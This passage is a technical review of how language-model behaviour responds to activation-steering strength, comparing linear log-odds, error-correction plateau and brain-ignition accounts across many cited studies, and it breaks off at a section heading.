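Taimeskhanov and colleagues took a fixed prompt, picked the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200, and tracked their probabilities at lower strengths. As the strength increased, most of the probabilities rose, peaked and fell, and a few rose throughout. The curves they show for GPT-2, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 8B all have this form. The pattern also held when they built the steering vector from only 10 texts on each side. When they steered an early layer, the probabilities still peaked, but the tokens were less often related to the concept.

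For whole concepts, they used 12 prompts, sampled 32 completions at each strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. The share of completions with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Three instruction-tuned judge models gave similar curves, while a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the predicted shape as "more often true than false" across the additional models, layers and concepts, but there were many exceptions. Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy. In some cases punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated before concept words could replace them.

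Steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" produced an irregular curve, partly because the judge misclassified some words. The measured share rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of it. Without that check, the early rise could have been mistaken for a real response at low doses.

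Under the standard instructions, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. This may explain why the concept's measured presence kept rising here but rose and then fell in several of the studies described earlier, whose graders looked for a trait or concept expressed in an answer. Those graders might reject a string of joyful words that this judge would accept.

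The results only partly support this view. They confirm the general shape of the curves, but a network with an internal switch could also produce an S-shaped curve in the share of answers, and 32 completions are too few to estimate probabilities of 1% or less well. A stronger test would compare the straight line with measured probabilities.

### Steering as a change of prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varying the prompt along with the steering strength. Their starting point is that examples in a prompt, like steering, can change a model's behaviour rather abruptly. As the prompt includes more questions answered in the style of some character, the model's behaviour changes little at first, then quickly shifts to that style and finally levels off.

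They describe both effects with Bayes' rule. The model's "belief" in a concept is the probability that it gives to answers consistent with that concept. In terms of odds, the belief after reading a prompt equals the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the prompt. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after the prompt = prior log-odds + log of the evidence ratio.

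The proposal is that steering changes the first term and examples change the second.

The argument for steering assumes that the concept has a linear representation, so a classifier can compute the concept's log-odds from the activation h as w·h + k, where w is a fixed vector and k is a constant. Steering adds αv to h, which changes the log-odds to w·h + k + α(w·v). The added term doesn't contain h, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, in proportion to α.

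Each example in the prompt also adds log-odds, but later examples add less than earlier ones. Earlier studies had found that this decline follows a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence from N examples grow as γN^(1−δ), with δ between 0 and 1. The full law is

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−δ),

where a is the effect of one unit of steering and b is the starting point without steering or examples.

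The crossover is the point where the behaviour becomes more likely than not, which means log-odds of zero. Setting the law to zero gives the number of examples needed at a given strength,

N* = [−(aα + b)/γ]^(1/(1−δ)),

or, solved for the strength instead,

α* = −(b + γN^(1−δ))/a.

In the earlier example a = 6 and b = −6, so without examples in the prompt the crossover lies at α* = 1. If examples in the prompt add 3 to the log-odds, the log-odds become −3 + 6α and the crossover moves to 0.5. At α = 0.5, the probability of the behaviour is then 50% instead of 5%. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, nine examples are enough to add 3. Reaching the crossover would take 36 examples without steering and 81 with steering at α = −0.5. The threshold in steering strength therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the vector.

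### How well the law predicts behaviour

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set corresponds to a persona that the model rarely adopts by default. Three of the personas have undesirable personality traits and two hold nihilistic views. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the tests favour behaviours with a full S-shaped curve.

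The researchers computed difference-of-means vectors, steered at layer 12 and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the logits, which avoids the sampling problem described above. They varied the steering strength between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, a finer grid than most steering studies use. They combined these strengths with 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences for each combination.

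The researchers then fitted the law's four constants to 725 averages for each persona and model. To test the fit, they left out the data for about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted it from the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

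| Model and task | Held-out correlation | Crossover correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five rare personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five rare personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five rare personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | Not given |
| Traits that are common without steering | 0.87 | Not given |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | Not given |

The last task used three labels, so the law isn't limited to yes-or-no answers. In the 70B model, a few examples were enough to bring out a persona, but steering and examples still combined in the same way.

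The law holds only over a limited range of strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the range was −3 to 3 for the three personality traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilistic views. At higher strengths the probability drifted towards 50%, even with very long prompts, whereas under the law it would approach 100%. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence for a straight line than they seem. Suppose that in the same example, steering left the log-odds at −6 up to α = 0.5, then raised them twice as fast as the straight line does, to 0 at α = 1 and 6 at α = 1.5. At the seven strengths in the first table, the probabilities under this rule correlate at 0.99 with those under the straight line. At α = 0.5, for instance, the log-odds differ by 3, but the probabilities are only 0.2% and 5%, so the difference hardly affects the correlation. A high correlation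 between probabilities can therefore be strong evidence for the crossover point without ruling out a flat start.

### What the law would explain in other studies

The additive law fits several earlier observations that weren't made to test it. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, instructions for using tools moved the midpoint of the refusal curve up in Llama and down in Qwen. Under the law, such instructions add or remove a fixed amount of log-odds, so they should shift the whole curve sideways without changing its slope in log-odds. The same kind of data could test this prediction.

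Frising and Balcells found that steering had no observable effect on questionnaire answers once the prompt described an extraverted character. Similarly, long prompts in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments brought the behaviour close to its maximum at every steering strength within the working range. If a character description adds enough log-odds, steering can't noticeably change the answer in either direction at doses that keep the output coherent.

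In free text, a concept also has many chances to appear. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of starting a mention of the Eiffel Tower, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of mentioning it. At 1% per token, that chance rises to 87%. So a reader who checks only whether the tower appears sees a large change while the probability per token is still small.

The chances are probably not independent, however, because each word the model writes becomes part of its context. A first mention of the tower may act like an example in the prompt and make the next mention more likely. Part of the steepness in free text could therefore come from amplification through the written words, whereas in ignition the amplification happens in the activations.

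### Log-odds measured directly

Measuring log-odds directly is a better test of the straight line. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14. They used a personality questionnaire and open-ended answers about seeking power and ten concepts from AxBench. For each question they took two finished answers, one with the concept and one without, and computed the probability of each answer word by word. The model's preference in log-odds is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

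Xu and colleagues found that the preference changed in a nearly straight line around α = 0, then the curves bent and levelled off at high strengths. This held for difference-of-means vectors, trained vectors, and even small changes to the model's weights. The result is the most direct support so far for the first view, because a general region of resistance at low doses would have made the curves flat around zero and steep further out.

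To describe the bend, they multiply the steering term and the starting preference by a factor that shrinks as the activation moves away from its usual region. With this factor, the fitted curves explain more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But the formula has nine adjustable constants, so a good fit to a smooth curve is not very surprising. The curves were less reliable on new questions. For the difference-of-means vector in Gemma, the curve fitted to the training questions fit the power-seeking test questions almost perfectly, but on the personality questionnaire it fit worse than a constant would.

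The log-odds show which of two given answers the model prefers, but both answers can be extremely unlikely. A steady rise in preference at low doses therefore doesn't mean that the model has begun to write about the concept. On the first view, this difference between preference and writing is why a threshold appears in the text but not in the log-odds.

Some researchers summarise the whole response with a single number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a common definition of steerability, the slope of the straight line that best fits the average response at several steering strengths. This makes vectors easy to compare, but a curve that starts flat can have the same fitted slope as one that doesn't.

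### The same shift for every prompt?

Bigelow and colleagues deliberately fitted their law to averages, but its derivation includes the stronger claim that steering adds the same log-odds whatever the prompt. Results for individual questions are evidence against that claim.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma-3-4B with BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. The researchers built a vector to favour correct answers, but it favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. A constant shift towards correct answers could not have this effect, so steering seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference in these experiments.

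In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences in the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun builds on earlier findings that a vector with a good average effect can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on some prompts, and attributes these failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a similar reason for failures of difference-of-means vectors. A model may represent a concept nonlinearly, so that the direction separating examples doesn't align with the direction that changes the output.

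Averaging over prompts can hide such differences. If steering raises the log-odds by 9 on some prompts and by 3 on others, the average can still look fairly straight, even though no prompt follows it. Averaging can also smooth out sharp thresholds that occur at different doses. The straight line is therefore well established for groups of prompts over a limited range of doses, but not for single prompts.

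Two-way odds also can't represent spillover between concepts, because they cover only one concept and its opposite. In *Stories in Space* (2026), increasing the steering strength systematically changed a model's measured beliefs about the emotions in a story, but steering for sadness also affected anger. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' account, concepts other than the target can gain or lose probability, but only through the next token, because the network has no internal process that several concepts share.

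### What happens between the steered layer and the output

Both theories pass over most of the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits of a real steered transformer as

logits = W·LN(h + αv + R(α)),

where LN is the final normalisation and R(α) is everything that the later layers add to the stream. Their simplified model omits both LN and R(α). One of their own results shows that the omission matters. When they steered the last layer, the tokens that took over at high strengths were generally those with the highest M, as the theory predicts. When they steered intermediate layers, they generally weren't.

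In the simple case where v is at right angles to h and later layers add nothing, normalisation divides the steering term by √(1 + η²), where η is the relative strength. At η = 0.5, the term is 89% of the size it would have if it grew linearly with η. At η = 1 it is 71%, and at η = 2 it is 45%. Normalisation can therefore produce a curve that starts straight, then bends and levels off, even without the departure from the activation's usual region that Xu and colleagues use to explain it.

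The later layers are harder to account for. Nearly any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough interval, so we learn little about the network from a straight response to very small doses. More surprisingly, in some models the response stays straight over a range of doses wide enough to make a rare behaviour usual, even though the activation passes through a dozen or more nonlinear layers. The first view describes this regularity but doesn't explain how the layers produce it, or why Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically works at only one or a few layers. If later layers cancelled small additions, R(α) would offset most of αv at low doses, and the log-odds themselves would stay flat.

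## The second view: the network corrects small disturbances

On the second view, later layers cancel most of a small change to the activations but let a large one through. The idea comes from a theory of how networks store and combine more concepts than they have dimensions. The theory and most of the experiments that test it were not about steering, so applying them to steering is partly inference.

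### Why a crowded network needs error correction

In this theory, a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its activations. An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network uses many more directions than that, so they are only nearly at right angles. This works because few features are active at once. However, when the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference.

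*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this interference for random directions. It is about √(k/d) when k features are active in d dimensions, on a scale where an active feature reads 1. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16, which is harmless for a single feature. But if the network stores 100,000 features, about 70 of the inactive ones will read above 0.5 by chance, in addition to the 100 active ones. Training may space the directions better than chance does, so real interference could be smaller.

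Interference becomes a bigger problem when a network computes new features from old ones, such as whether two features are both present, and keeps all of them in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out that the error can then grow exponentially with depth. If it doubled at every layer, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after seven layers. According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), accumulating errors had limited an earlier construction to a single layer.

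Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with error-correction layers, which return the same features with much less interference. They prove that such a network with d neurons per layer can carry out a deep logical computation on about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof doesn't show that training produces such networks, and it assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once.

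To see how this could affect steering, suppose each layer replaces a feature's reading x with 3x² − 2x³. This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, lowers readings between 0 and 0.5, and raises those between 0.5 and 1. The table shows what then happens to a feature that was off until steering raised it to the reading in the first column.

| Reading after the push | After one layer | After two layers | After four layers |
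|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Each step is smooth and fairly gentle, but four of them together act much like a switch. If a network behaves like this example, later activations should barely respond to small pushes, and the response should become more abrupt as more layers follow the push.

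### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested the first prediction in the 12-layer model GPT-2 small. In ten-token texts, they rotated the residual stream activation at the last token, just before the second layer, towards random directions while keeping its length constant. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

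When the rotation started from a real activation, the output barely changed until about 40 degrees. The output changed immediately when the rotation started from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel call the region of little change an activation plateau.

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in log-odds, so it would look flat at first even if log-odds changed linearly with the size of the disturbance. The comparison with artificial activations is therefore essential, because this effect can't explain why real and artificial activations differ. However, Heimersheim and Mendel concede that GPT-2 may simply behave oddly on activations unlike any it normally produces.

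Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, avoided the problem with KL divergence by measuring how far the final layer's activation moved. They found plateaus again, though on this measure the plateaus slope gently rather than being flat. When they pushed towards another real activation, this distance rose most steeply, on average, when the push had a length of about 21, or 0.37 of the typical activation length. For pushes towards random activations, the figure was 0.47 of the typical length. Louapre's flat region for the Eiffel Tower ended at a similar relative strength, about a third, but Louapre used a different model, layer and measure, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

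Giglemiani and colleagues found less pronounced plateaus around activations they assembled from sparse autoencoder features than around real activations. Resistance to a push may therefore depend on more than which features are present. A steered activation is also partly artificial, so it may resist a further push less than the original would.

### Stable regions and their borders

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied what happens beyond a plateau. They moved the activation at the last token in 50 equal steps from its value in one prompt to its value in another. They did this after the first layer of OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured the effect after the last layer.

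For example, one pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped near the middle, then stayed close to the second's. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp borders, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

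With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight, so the transformer's design alone doesn't produce the borders. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Other researchers have since reported a sharp switch between mixed country names, which the third view explains by ignition.

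The jump between prompts is only a partial analogy for steering. Each path between prompts ends at another real activation, where the model behaves normally again. Adding a steering vector does not necessarily lead to a real activation, and a strong enough vector makes the model produce gibberish.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced where the jump arises in GPT-2 Large. They again compared prompts that differed only in the last token, and recorded the response at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the border between them, as in the made-up correction step. Starting the change later in the network gave a smoother curve, mainly because fewer layers remained to sharpen it.

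They then held the output of one type of component constant while they changed the activation. The plateaus disappeared when they froze the feed-forward networks, but freezing attention had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus, which suggests that they don't depend on normalisation, though this version was made from a model that originally had it. The detailed analysis focused on prompt pairs that showed plateaus, and other pairs gave fairly straight curves.

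### Do feature directions get through more easily?

Error correction should remove interference without removing real features, so a push concentrated on one feature should leave the plateau sooner than a push of the same size spread over many. Heimersheim and Mendel first seemed to confirm this, using the direction towards another real activation as a stand-in for a few features. Lee and Heimersheim found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) that the test was flawed, because moving towards another activation also subtracts the original one, which itself has a large effect. With directions that avoided this, real and random activations gave nearly the same result.

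Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) designed a better test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. Their main candidates for features are 33 contrastive directions, each computed as a difference between mean activations, like many steering vectors. These cover 14 concepts (such as gender and wealth), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. For gender, they subtracted the mean activation for sentences like "She ran home" from the mean for sentences like "He ran home".

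The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B and 30 anchor prompts, each the first five tokens of a web text. At layer 2, the researchers rotated the last token's activation a towards a direction d:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u,

where u is the unit vector along the part of d at right angles to a. The length stays constant, so any response comes from the change of direction. They measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, and took the median over the 30 prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this median exceeds a chosen level. For each pair of directions, they set the level at half the maximum response of the less responsive one.

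They measured this angle for two directions separately and for mixtures of them, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, after making the two perpendicular. The angles closely fitted the equation

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the breaking angles of the pure directions and θ is that of the mixture. This leaves the exponent p as the only unknown.

If p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, after adjusting for the two directions' different sensitivities, so no direction is privileged. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push, so the pure directions are privileged. For example, if both pure directions break the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture breaks it at 30 degrees when p = 2, 31.5 when p = 2.3, and 34.7 when p = 3.2. As p grows without limit, the angle for this mixture approaches 45 degrees, and in the limit each pure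 direction has an independent threshold.

The theory requires p to be above 2 because a response with p = 2 can't single out more directions than the activation has dimensions, and superposition involves many more features than dimensions.

| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
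| MELBO (found by maximising the effect on later layers) | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |
| Principal components (main directions of variation) | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |

The most informative control uses differences between unrelated activations, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built exactly like the contrastive directions, except that the paired texts had no concept in common. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

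The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and many variations of the method, the average p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

The true value of p may be higher, because the contrastive directions probably match the model's features only roughly. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But this network differs greatly from a language model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact values.

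The exponent shows that some directions are special, but not that the response to them starts flat. It compares the angles at which different directions reach the same level, and a straight dose-response curve would also reach that level at some angle. The evidence for a flat start comes from the plateau experiments, which have other possible explanations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training may have made the model generally robust, or that later layers may pull unusual activations back towards the normal range without treating individual features separately.

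A high p also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. One result from the test bears on the third view. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to directions in Qwen3.6-27B from J-lens, Anthropic's method for finding the words a model is poised to say. They concluded that error correction doesn't treat these directions differently from others.

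### The threshold of a pure and a mixed vector

If steering vectors follow the same rule, a vector along a true feature should have a lower threshold than a mixture of features. This is an inference, because the experiments measured movement in a late layer, not the text the model generates. Under the equation, an even mixture of n equally sensitive, orthogonal features would need an estimated n^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push of a single feature.

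At p = 2.3, a mixture of two features needs 5% more, a mixture of ten needs 16% more, and a mixture of 100 needs 35% more. At p = 3.2, these figures are 14%, 54% and 137%. For two features, the difference would be too small to detect with the widely spaced doses of most steering studies. The difference could matter for a noisy vector that spreads its push over many features. The unstable formality vector that barely affected Mistral-7B may have been such a vector.

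The first two views both predict a lower threshold for a cleaner vector, so finding one wouldn't decide between them. On the first view, the log-odds rise in proportion to the part of the vector that points in the effective direction, so a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to that direction needs 25% more strength than a perfectly aligned one to have the same effect. Only the second view predicts that the log-odds stay nearly flat before they rise.

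### From one token in an early layer to ordinary steering

Most plateau experiments changed one token near the start of the network, in prompts of five to ten tokens. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, often at every position and throughout a long answer. Steering in later layers should weaken plateaus because fewer layers remain to correct the push. Steering many tokens should also weaken them, because the small uncorrected effects from each token can add up when attention combines them.

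The evidence from different layers is mixed but leans towards the second view. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother change when they intervened after layer 7 than after layer 1, but still saw a jump. Lee and Heimersheim's experiment is the closest to ordinary steering. They added vectors at every position in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, halfway through the network, and still found an initial plateau. However, they measured it by KL divergence, which starts flat even when log-odds change linearly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found p above 2 at layers 5, 10 and 20, and also when they added the vector instead of rotating, but this result concerns which directions are privileged, not whether the response starts flat.

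Other work shows more directly that later layers cancel part of what earlier ones add. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks an injected steering vector through the network and reports that the change along the vector decays exponentially over later layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports that five of seven major model families have layers that counteract part of the preceding layer's output.

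Cancellation creates a threshold only if later layers remove a larger share of small additions than of large ones. If they removed 80% of every addition, the dose-response curve would stretch sideways by a factor of five but would not gain a flat start. Exponential decay across layers is compatible with either case.

The strongest evidence against the second view is Xu and colleagues' finding that, in ordinary steering, log-odds change almost linearly with dose near zero. That result may still be compatible with plateaus, because it concerns the probabilities of finished answers. If an answer expresses a concept, its words may already have activated the concept's feature, so steering would strengthen a feature that was already past its threshold. The clearest plateaus also appeared with random directions, which, according to the theory, error correction should suppress the most. To test whether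 ordinary steering has plateaus too, researchers could measure log-odds at closely spaced low doses, using the same vector in early and middle layers, on prompts where the concept is absent.

### Recovery partway through an answer

A model can also correct the effects of steering in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie and colleagues asked models to explain everyday and technical matters. They steered the models towards an unrelated topic by adding a sparse autoencoder feature at every token of the answer. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, this time mostly on topic.

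When steered, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the new attempt was better than the first. In four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families, successful recoveries stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, slightly below the dose at which the average first attempt scored 30 out of 100. Weaker steering leaves little to correct, and stronger steering makes the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

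A control experiment suggests that this behaviour has a different mechanism from the error correction in the theory. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering it. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded. In a matched test with steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic words is therefore enough to trigger a restart. This kind of recovery can't explain a flat start, because at low doses the text contains nothing off topic for the model to react to.

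It is less clear what happens after the restart. McKenzie and colleagues compared 447 successful recoveries with steered text that followed an equally long on-topic passage. On a 100-point relevance scale, the recovered text averaged 54.5, while steered text averaged 30.4 after the on-topic passage and 8.7 without one. The on-topic context explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to steering or from the particular wording of the correction. Selection may also contribute, because the researchers included only successful recoveries.

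Some internal features affect how often the model restarts. Switching off 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features didn't reduce successful recoveries. Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%.

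## Ignition in the brain: the model and its evidence

The third explanation for thresholds, ignition, comes from research on consciousness. Neuroscientists look for it in the surge of brain activity that occurs when a person becomes aware of a faint stimulus. Like steering studies, their experiments vary the strength of a stimulus in small steps and record both behaviour and internal activity. The comparison with steering concerns whether brain activity switches between two states and how researchers can tell, not whether ignition explains conscious experience.

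### The global neuronal workspace

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain is largely a collection of specialised processors, such as those for vision, language or movement, which work in parallel and without awareness. According to Baars, people become conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace" that all these processors can read. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues later suggested that this workspace is a network of neurons with long connections, spread across the brain but concentrated in prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex.

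A stimulus first sends a signal through the areas that process it, and several signals may compete for the workspace. If one is strong enough, the workspace neurons respond and send activity back to the areas the signal came from, which strengthens it. This loop can keep the information active after the stimulus has gone and broadcast it to the other processors, so that the person can name it, remember it or act on it. A weaker signal fades before the loop can sustain it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the workspace as a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time. This would explain why people overlook obvious events while they concentrate on something else.

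Recordings from inside the brain fit this contrast between a fading wave and a broadcast. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) flashed words to ten patients with electrodes in their brains. Words made invisible by a mask still activated many areas, but mostly within the first 300 milliseconds and without the coordinated activity between distant areas that visible words produced.

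### A unit that excites itself

The feedback loop is the core of the theory, and a single unit is enough to show how it creates a threshold. Let x be the activity of a group of neurons, from 0 to 1, and I the input from the stimulus. The unit also receives its own activity back, multiplied by a feedback strength w. Its activity changes according to

τ · dx/dt = −x + S(wx + I − b), with S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

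Here τ sets the speed, b sets how much input the unit needs, and S is the same S-curve that turns log-odds into a probability. The activity stops changing when x = S(wx + I − b), which we can solve for the input:

I = b − wx + ln(x/(1 − x)).

The slope of this expression is 1/(x(1 − x)) − w, and its first term is always at least 4. If w is less than 4, the input always rises with x, so each input has exactly one resting activity. If w is greater than 4, a range of inputs has three solutions. The outer two are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point between them.

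The table compares weak feedback (w = 2, b = 3) with strong feedback (w = 8, b = 6). These values of b centre both curves on an input of 2.

| Input I | Weak feedback | Strong feedback, input rising slowly from 0 | Strong feedback, input falling slowly from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

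With weak feedback, activity rises gradually and depends only on the current input. With strong feedback, activity stays low until the input reaches 3.07, then jumps from 0.15 to 0.99. When the input falls, activity stays high until the input drops to 0.93. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. If b is 4.5 instead of 6, both switching points move down by 1.5, to 1.57 and −0.57. Once switched on, the unit then stays active when the input returns to zero, as the workspace is supposed to do after a brief flash.

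The model also explains how identical stimuli can have opposite outcomes. With strong feedback and an input of 2, the tipping point is x = 0.5. If random fluctuations leave the activity at 0.45, it falls back to 0.02, but if they leave it at 0.55, it climbs to 0.98. Over many trials, the final activity forms two groups with little in between.

At w = 3.9, just below the critical value, the curve is 40 times as steep at its midpoint as it would be without feedback, yet each input still has only one resting activity. Two stable states can also occur without ignition. The error-correction example in the previous section pushes intermediate readings towards 0 or 1 too, but over successive layers rather than over time. In workspace theory, ignition also spreads the active state to many areas, which can then use the same information.

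This unit settles at a fixed level, but *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* (2017) reports that real brain activity during conscious perception is transient. Small differences in the brain's initial state tend to disappear, but large ones can send its activity along a different course, and the person then doesn't consciously see the stimulus.

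### Masked digits

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, looked for this kind of switch in human vision. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then showed letters around the same place as a mask, which keeps people from seeing the digit if it follows quickly. The mask started at one of six delays, from 16 to 100 milliseconds after the start of the digit. After each trial, participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated its visibility on a continuous scale.

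Both measures followed an S-shaped curve, with average midpoints of 40.8 milliseconds for judging the digit and 43.9 for seeing it. At intermediate delays the visibility ratings formed two groups, one at zero and one at the maximum. In scalp recordings, the earliest responses over visual areas hardly depended on the delay. Slightly later responses grew with the delay but didn't follow an S-shaped curve. Only the P3, a wave that peaked about 370 milliseconds after the digit appeared, followed the same kind of curve as the ratings. The P3 was also the only response that differed significantly between seen and unseen digits at a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds.

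Participants still compared unseen digits with 5 more accurately than chance at delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, and at 50 milliseconds these digits evoked a weak P3. The results therefore show a threshold for seeing the digit, but not a range of stimulus strengths that have no effect.

### Two groups of trials at the threshold

*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) examined the variation between trials, because the average P3 can't show whether the brain has two states. Suppose two states are a distance of 1 apart, and responses within each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall standard deviation is 0.1 if every trial ends in the same state, but about 0.5 if half end in each. If the brain has two states, variation should therefore peak at the threshold, where trials split between them, whereas in a simple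 gradual model it doesn't.

Twenty participants heard vowels in background noise at several levels of loudness. Their audibility ratings formed two groups near the threshold, and every participant's ratings varied most there. Brain activity up to about 250 milliseconds after the vowel fitted a gradual model best. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, a two-state model was more than 95% likely to be the better description. After that, the gradual model fitted best again.

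The two-state model also predicts that an unheard vowel, however loud, leaves late activity at the same level as no vowel. Activity between 300 and 400 milliseconds closely matched this prediction. The weak P3 for unseen digits in Del Cul and colleagues' study suggests that the low state isn't always so uniform.

### Signals lost on the way to frontal cortex

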